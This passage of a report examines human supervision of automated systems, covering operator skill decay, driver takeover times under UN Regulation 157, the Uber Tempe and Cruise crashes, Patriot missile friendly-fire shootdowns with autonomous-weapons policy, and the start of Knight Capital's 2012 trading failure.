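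In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Manual skills decline without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at controlling the process. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

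The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, so the operator learns of the fault only once it is severe.

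She also points out that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned to run it by hand, but their successors never will. This is a particular problem for systems like Honeywell's, which the company promotes as a way for less experienced operators to run plants as well as veterans while older staff retire. That may work while the system is running. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

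Drills and simulators provide the main evidence against a pessimistic reading of Bainbridge. No operator failed in the 98 alarm drills that Bridges and colleagues report, and the reactor crews that Beare and colleagues tested on a simulator generally responded in time. People can evidently carry out a rarely needed response if they have rehearsed it.

The formula that Bridges and colleagues use for practice gives a rough idea of how much rehearsal could help at a plant like Yokkaichi. Suppose that each operator adjusted the valves 250 times a year before the AI took over, and that all other conditions are normal:

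| Practice per operator | Practice factor | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 times a year | 1.0 | 0.08% |
| Once a month | 6.2 | 0.5% |
| Once a year | 27 | 2.2% |

By this estimate, even operators who practice monthly are about six times as likely to make a mistake as before. But the consultancy developed the method for single responses to alarms, and keeping a column steady by hand for hours is probably harder to relearn.

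Neither the drills nor the simulator trials compared operators before and after years of supervising an AI, so they don't directly test Bainbridge's claim. They also used faults that someone had foreseen. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control, or simulator practice where that was impractical, but pointed out that unforeseen faults can't be simulated. She therefore wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as specific responses.

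Regular manual control might reduce the AI's steam savings only slightly. If the Yokkaichi plant had four teams, and each ran the column by hand for one 12-hour shift a month, the AI would be off for two days in 30 and the steam saving would fall from 40% to about 37%. Switching back and forth is also practical in at least some plants, since Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller during their trials.

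Practicing manual control while the plant is running normally would still leave out the hardest part, which is taking over a process that is already in trouble. A plant could test this on a simulator by switching off the AI without warning during a disturbance and timing how long operators take to stabilize the process.

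## Automated driving: handing control back within seconds

A driver who takes over from an automated car faces the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms, but has seconds rather than minutes to work out what is happening. How hard this is depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for drivers is between Levels 2 and 3.

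At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and step in when the car makes a mistake. In this report's terms, the driver is on the loop. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver is out of the loop and may look away until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within the area and conditions it was designed for.

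A Level 2 driver often gets no request to take over and has to notice the danger unaided. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the minimum came, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

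The danger often peaks after the driver is formally back in control. This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, since a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130. The sequence for handing back control is as follows:

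1. The car issues a "transition demand". If it knows of the reason in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it could still stop before getting there. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, and it must turn off any film or game on its built-in screens.
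3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more insistent.
4. The driver takes over, for example by steering, or by braking with a hand on the wheel.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and comes to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while this is happening.

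The car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it begins braking to a stop, so a crash need not follow if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, it would travel 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². To stop before a motorway exit, it would have to ask the driver to take over at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

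When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake by itself, with full force if necessary, or to swerve if it can do so safely. Chemical plants similarly leave slow problems to operators and fast ones to interlocks. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

Stopping is less reliably safe for a car than for most of the equipment in earlier sections. A car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its own lane, where other vehicles may be approaching at motorway speed. The rules therefore require the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over, using at least two signs, such as blinking and head movements. If it hasn't detected two signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must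 issue a transition demand.

In the slowest case, a driver who falls asleep could trigger the warning after 30 seconds, the demand after 45 and the stopping manoeuvre after 55. At 130 km/h, the car would by then have driven itself about two kilometres, which is acceptable only if it can handle the road alone for that long.

### How long drivers take

The largest collection of evidence is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds between the averages of 520 experimental conditions. Individual drivers vary more, because each condition's average combines fast and slow drivers.

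Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that many experiments underestimate take-over times because they repeat the test. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when the experimenters gave them more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they feel they need to. Someone who isn't in a hurry may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first.

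In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph, once while monitoring the automation and once while reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car prompted them to take or give up control, and they could wait until they felt safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives medians because a few very slow responses would distort a mean. The middle half of the responses fell within a 1.6-second range when drivers were monitoring and a 2.4-second range when they were reading.

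He then repeated the test on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla. They were faster than in the simulator, but all had received extra training and had a safety driver beside them.

*Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a Department for Transport report, tested the ten-second rule more directly, with 97 people in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Each person did eight drives, some with nothing to do and others while reading, eating, drinking, solving a puzzle or using a phone. The car prompted them to take over because of roadworks or cleared congestion. They had 30 seconds to respond, and nobody told them about the ten-second rule.

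| Experiment | Typical takeover time | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 129 studies | Mean 2.72 s | 19.79 s (average of the slowest group) |
| Eriksson and Stanton, monitoring | Median 4.57 s | 25.75 s |
| Eriksson and Stanton, reading | Median 6.06 s | 20.99 s |
| Eriksson's motorway test | Median 3.08 s | 15.41 s |
| Department for Transport | Means of 3.1 to 5.3 s, depending on task and site | 24.40 s |

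The slowest times are all well over ten seconds, even though the typical times are all well under it. The slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment came from a driver who was supposed to be monitoring the car, so looking at the road does not guarantee a quick takeover.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the mean

Suppose a car maker tests two warning sounds, each on 100 drivers. With the first sound, every driver takes over in 5 seconds. With the second, 98 drivers take 4 seconds and two take 20. The second sound has the better average, 4.3 seconds, but two of its drivers miss a ten-second limit. A car maker that compared only the averages would pick the worse sound.

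Real takeover times resemble those of the second group. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a time limit based on the average gives some drivers too little time. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that the published averages leave out people who never responded.

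Small experiments can't measure how often drivers fail to respond to a request to take back control, because such failures are rare. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, drivers took back control roughly 300 times in total while reading. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still have been 1%. At that rate, a fleet of cars that made 10,000 requests a day would have 100 unanswered requests a day. Under the UN rules, each would normally end with a car stopping on a motorway.

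Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. In the articles that Liang and colleagues reviewed, takeovers improved as the time limit rose above what drivers needed, then got worse when it became unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin. This prediction would have to be most accurate for unusual drivers, who are the hardest to predict.

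In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from studies of emergencies, could be too short for ordinary handovers and make drivers swerve or brake harshly. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and a ban on handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. Both measures seem more promising than a louder warning because they deal with the causes of the delay.

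### Hands on the wheel

Experiments usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the steering wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. These actions are easy to measure, but a driver can do either without knowing why the car asked for help. Two studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Drivers need longer to understand more complex situations.

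In the British experiment, a regulator who looked only at takeover times would have missed that most phone users had not completely stopped their game or film when they began to drive. At UCL, only about 12% of people playing a game on a handheld phone, and 16% of those watching a film on a mounted one, completely stopped first. At both sites, over 90% of magazine readers put the magazine away. The phone users at UCL were not especially slow to take over, probably partly because most of them skipped that step.

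Participants also rarely checked their mirrors. After taking over, they were supposed to slow down for the roadworks or speed up with the traffic, which would suggest they had understood the situation. About 17% at UCL and 10% at Loughborough didn't reach the right speed within 30 seconds. Distraction doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the roadworks drives at UCL, people with nothing else to do took an average of 18.9 seconds to reach the right speed, and those with a handheld phone took 19.0. At Loughborough, the averages were 2.6 and 3.6 seconds. The times at the two sites are so far apart that differences between the simulators probably account for much of the gap.

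Drivers also need time after they take control. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h. The car always signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have hit a crash scene ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. Drivers did best and felt most comfortable when they had about five to six seconds left after taking control. A driver who needed 2.72 seconds to take over, the average from Zhang and colleagues, would have had only 4.3 seconds left.

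When there is a real obstacle, the time a driver needs should include the manoeuvre as well as the takeover. A driver who takes 6 seconds to put down a magazine and take over, then another 5 to change lanes, needs 11 seconds in total but would still meet a ten-second takeover limit.

### Tempe, 2018: a safety driver with no warning

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

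| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects her, and the software reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 | The classification changes back to vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | It alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | It changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changes to unknown object, now partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around it |
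| 1.2 | It changes to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was more than 100 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact, and at about 20 metres a second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 29 metres. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross the road without using a crossing.

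Uber had added the one-second delay because the software often detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During the delay, the car was meant to recheck the hazard or the driver to take over, but no alarm sounded until the delay had ended. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the delay began, it would still have hit her, but at roughly half the speed, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking built in by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

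This left the safety driver to handle the emergency. According to the NTSB, she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB considered her inattention the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Figures in Eriksson's thesis support this. Google's professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond when the automation failed. Someone that fast would have had to recognise the danger about 2.3 seconds before impact to stop in time. In the dark, though, a person might have noticed Herzberg later than the radar did.

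The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent inattention. Months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining driver had to stay alert alone for hours while the car usually needed no help. In its safety plan, Uber treated her as an independent safeguard against software errors, but it had no effective way to ensure that she was watching. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software.

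### Cars without a driver

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, so companies such as Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, employ remote staff. According to Waymo's 2024 description, a car that encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, can send a question and camera images to a person, who answers or suggests a route. The car's software stays in control throughout and can reject the advice, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers the car over a network.

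Remote staff can't prevent an imminent collision. If their answer takes 15 seconds to arrive, a car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres before receiving it. The car therefore has to brake for a child by itself and be able to stop somewhere safe if no answer comes.

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car that can't resolve a situation proposes a manoeuvre, and a "technical supervisor" approves or refuses it. If the connection fails, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The supervisor is in the loop for that manoeuvre, and a slow answer does little harm as long as the car is waiting in a safe place. In Britain, the Department for Transport describes an operator for cars with no user in charge, typically an organisation that responds to the car's alerts, maintains it and insures it.

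International rules for such cars are less settled than those for lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle regulations for a vote scheduled for June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a structured argument that their system is safe.

Waiting is more harmful when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm first. The company later explained that a sudden rise in these requests had created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. The operators at Milford Haven had the same problem with alarms. Hiring enough staff for the average number of requests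 isn't enough when one event causes many at once. If 100 requests arrive together and ten people each need 30 seconds per request, the last car waits five minutes for an answer.

An automatic move to a safe state can also cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but in this case the safe state was to remain stopped.

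## Air defence: approving or vetoing an engagement in about a minute

A driverless car can usually stop, though stopping sometimes does harm. An air-defence crew has no equivalent option when radar shows a possible incoming missile, because holding fire may let a missile kill the people they are protecting, and firing may kill everyone aboard a friendly aircraft.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Both cases are unusually well documented and directly relevant to a dispute about how much control people should keep over weapons.

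### The loop terms in the weapons debate

Much of that dispute uses the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, noted that people often divided robotic weapons into three categories. Human-in-the-loop weapons use force only on a person's command. Human-on-the-loop weapons choose targets and attack under an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons choose targets and attack without any human input.

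Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The term covered both out-of-the-loop weapons and those whose human supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. The payment clerk in the first section, who could not cancel a transfer in time, was out of the loop for the same reason. Many countries already had defences that fired automatically at incoming munitions, and Human Rights Watch described these as precursors to fully autonomous weapons.

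In the same month, the US Defense Department issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared this vocabulary with its own:

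| Human Rights Watch | Closest term in the directive |
|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in 2012) |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system, which also includes the supervised kind |

A missile defence system that an operator watches and can stop is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, but Human Rights Watch would not necessarily call it "fully autonomous". The directive's 2023 version removed the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this version defines an operator as a person.

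### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although many people have thought it does. Human Rights Watch (2013) welcomed the first version as requiring a human in the loop. In 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and says he was wrong. The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, also explains.

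The directive mostly requires review and testing. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive it. But the directive exempts some operator-supervised systems from this senior review, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time to consider even one target, while a saturation attack has too many targets for people to consider each one. The operators at Milford Haven also had too many things to consider individually.

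The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning objects. The Department of Defense's 2012 version permitted similar defences but excluded "selecting humans as targets". Neither wording protects people inside an object that the software has misidentified.

A flexible standard is reasonable, because the level of judgement appropriate for a slow attack on a building may be impossible against a missile. But it makes compliance hard to check. Patriot had long operated under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that no one ever clearly defined the requirement, and that officials considered it met even with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

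### Policy and treaty talks in 2026

The 2023 version was still the latest in GlobalSpec's document history in mid-2026, but its terms remain in dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command.

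Governments have not agreed on binding international rules for autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Three weeks later, a conference in Geneva on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Decisions there need consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

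The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Neither this phrase nor "appropriate levels of human judgment" specifies what a supervisor with one minute to decide must be able to do.

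### Patriot's two modes

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but has few other opportunities to influence an automatic engagement.

According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way and the risk of a mistake mattered less. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the objects on its radar are more varied and harder to identify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use the automatic mode.

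That changed after engineers upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because these engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control directly. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this reliance in a 1992 paper. The paper had little effect at the time, but after the 2003 shootdowns one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

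### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them. They sent an electronic identification request, received no reply and fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

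According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the air defence crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

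The crew had little information that could have contradicted the computer:

| Source | What the crew had | Could it have shown the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar display | A missile symbol | No, because it showed the computer's own conclusion |
| Encrypted identification signal | No reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power | Yes, if the Tornado had replied |
| Unencrypted identification signal | Nothing, because the battery had not loaded the codes | Possibly, unless the power failure had stopped this reply too |
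| Battalion headquarters' view of the airspace | Only radio contact, relayed by a nearby battery | Probably |

The absence of a reply to the encrypted signal was one of the signs the computer used to identify hostile missiles. When the air defence crew got no reply, they were therefore partly confirming the computer's conclusion with the same evidence rather than checking it independently. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their equipment had failed, so they couldn't use the procedures for an aircraft without identification.

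The battery lacked a direct link to headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

Training also made the crews less likely to question the display. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. A US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had declined.

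The published accounts leave some doubt about the battery's mode. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that they approved it, but Hawley blames the Army's reliance on the automatic mode for both shootdowns. The mode probably made little difference here, since a crew who believed the display would have approved the launch or, in automatic mode, let it proceed.

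### The US Navy F-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker detected a Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed the plane, killing the pilot.

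Standby was supposed to work as an approval gate, but the director had to use the same command to prepare a launcher and to let it fire. With a separate command for each, the order would not have started an attack.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. The evidence may have been enough for investigators who knew the track was false, but the director had to interpret it within seconds, and the crews had learned to trust the system.

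### Too little time, or no reason to object

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time, but they fired before they had to. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would have helped by bringing new evidence. If the display had stayed the same, the crew could have studied it for ten minutes and still had no good reason to disagree with it.

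Because communications equipment was missing, the crew may not have had time to get the information they lacked. If they needed 10 seconds to notice the track and 5 to fire, they would have had 45 seconds of the minute left for a check. A 30-second direct call to headquarters would fit, but a 60-second message through another battery would not.

If operators have good information but too little time to use it, designers can make the system detect threats earlier or automate the response. Operators who have time but no independent information need another source of evidence, and practice in recognising when the system is wrong. Requiring them to approve each launch would not help much, because they would have no basis for refusing.

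The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. It also recommended repairing the identification system and improving the exchange of information between air-defence systems. The identification system's poor performance was unsurprising because it had already failed in many exercises.

The F-18 case is partly a third kind of problem. The director could have decided not to engage, but didn't realise that the order to prepare was a decision to engage.

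A crew that has been waiting for hours may make a bad decision even with good information. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it didn't make training much longer. As of 2017, similar incidents were still occurring in tests of new software, particularly when crews met situations they hadn't trained for.

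### The case for automatic fire

The best argument for automatic fire is that a missile may arrive before a person can decide, so requiring approval would let it through. The problem is worse in a saturation attack. Suppose that 12 missiles appear together, each needs an interceptor within 60 seconds, and an operator takes 10 seconds to approve each launch. The operator can approve only six launches in time, and the other six missiles get through. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation.

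Patriot's record against real missiles in 2003 also supports this argument. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

It can even be right to fire when there is considerable doubt. Suppose that a missile would kill 20 people, a mistaken shot would kill an aircraft's crew of two, and an interceptor always hits. If *p* is the probability that the target is a missile, firing costs fewer lives on average when

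20 × *p* > 2 × (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above about 9%. Real decisions also involve law and responsibility, but the example shows why a crew under attack can't simply treat holding fire as the safe choice.

Humans can make the same mistakes. In a third incident in 2003, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because it appeared to be an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

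After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. There were no further shootdowns, but there were no more enemy missiles either, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the restriction was wise.

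### The case for human approval

A mistaken launch can kill people and cannot be undone. Requiring approval lets a person use information the software lacks, such as a radio message about a returning aircraft. It also makes the system hold fire if nobody acts, which is the better default when most objects in the sky are friendly.

In Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, and there were only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which was one for every 20,500 friendly flights but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. If there had been 900 missiles among the same flights and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of its engagements would have been wrong. An automatic mode that is suitable for a massive attack can therefore be much less suitable when attacks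 are rare, even if the software is the same.

An enemy may also try to exploit automatic fire. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive lists jamming, decoys and "spoofing" (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure. A person may recognise an implausible pattern that the software's designers didn't foresee, unless the enemy has deceived that person too.

Human Rights Watch argues more broadly that robots would lack the judgement to distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, and that it would be unclear who should answer for an unlawful attack. The first objection is strongest for weapons that attack people and weaker for those that intercept missiles, although software can mistake an aircraft for a missile. The second applies to both, and the proposed reprimand in the F-18 case shows how easily blame can fall on a supervisor who had little real control.

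The case for approval is therefore strongest when a person has independent information and enough time to use it. In the example with 20 potential victims, firing immediately is better if the crew can learn nothing more. If they can identify the aircraft in 20 seconds and still have time to intercept a missile, checking first makes sense.

### Deciding when to switch on the automatic mode

People can also control a system before an attack by deciding when and where it may fire automatically. They have more time for this decision than for approving an individual launch. In this report's terms, a commander is in the loop for switching on automatic firing. The operators are on the loop for each launch if they can still stop it, and out of the loop if they can't.

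For a system like Patriot, a commander might permit automatic fire only if:

- sensors or intelligence suggest that a missile attack is likely;
- friendly aircraft are outside the area or in agreed corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended for returning aircraft;
- the battery has current identification codes and a direct link to headquarters;
- the mode applies only to objects classified as ballistic missiles, and ends at a fixed time.

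The battery that shot down the Tornado would not have met the third condition. The fourth would also have excluded the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. But the fourth condition would not have prevented the F-18 shootdown, because the system had identified its target as a ballistic missile.

Directive 3000.09 is compatible with this approach. It requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further input from an operator. They must also give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

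The essay in War on the Rocks goes further and argues for dropping the loop terms, because they imply continuous oversight that even many conventional weapons don't have. It would emphasise the judgement people exercise when they authorise force before deploying a weapon. This suits weapons such as artillery shells, which nobody can recall once fired. But Patriot's operators can stop an engagement, sometimes even after launch, and having authorised force beforehand is no reason to give up that ability.

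Prior authorisation works only if conditions stay roughly as the commander expected. A damaged aircraft may leave its corridor, or its identification equipment may fail, as the Tornado's did. Everyone who gives orders also needs to see which mode is active, as the F-18 case shows.

Surprise attacks are harder to deal with. If a missile arrives in 60 seconds and a commander needs 90 to authorise the automatic mode, the mode is useless unless it is already on. That gives commanders a reason to leave it on permanently, without anyone deciding whether current conditions justify it. Patriot could return to semi-automatic mode every hour unless a commander renewed the authorisation, but it would be less prepared for a missile that arrived just after the authorisation expired.

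## Knight Capital, 2012: trading faster than people can react

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made about 1,500 unintended trades a second, too many for anyone to judge one by one. By comparison, a Patriot missile crew had about a minute to judge one target. But the fault at Knight lasted about 45 minutes, which should have been long enough for someone to disconnect the software. Knight lost more than $460 million.

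### The server with the old code

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to a software update. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

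SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old Power Peg code on all eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

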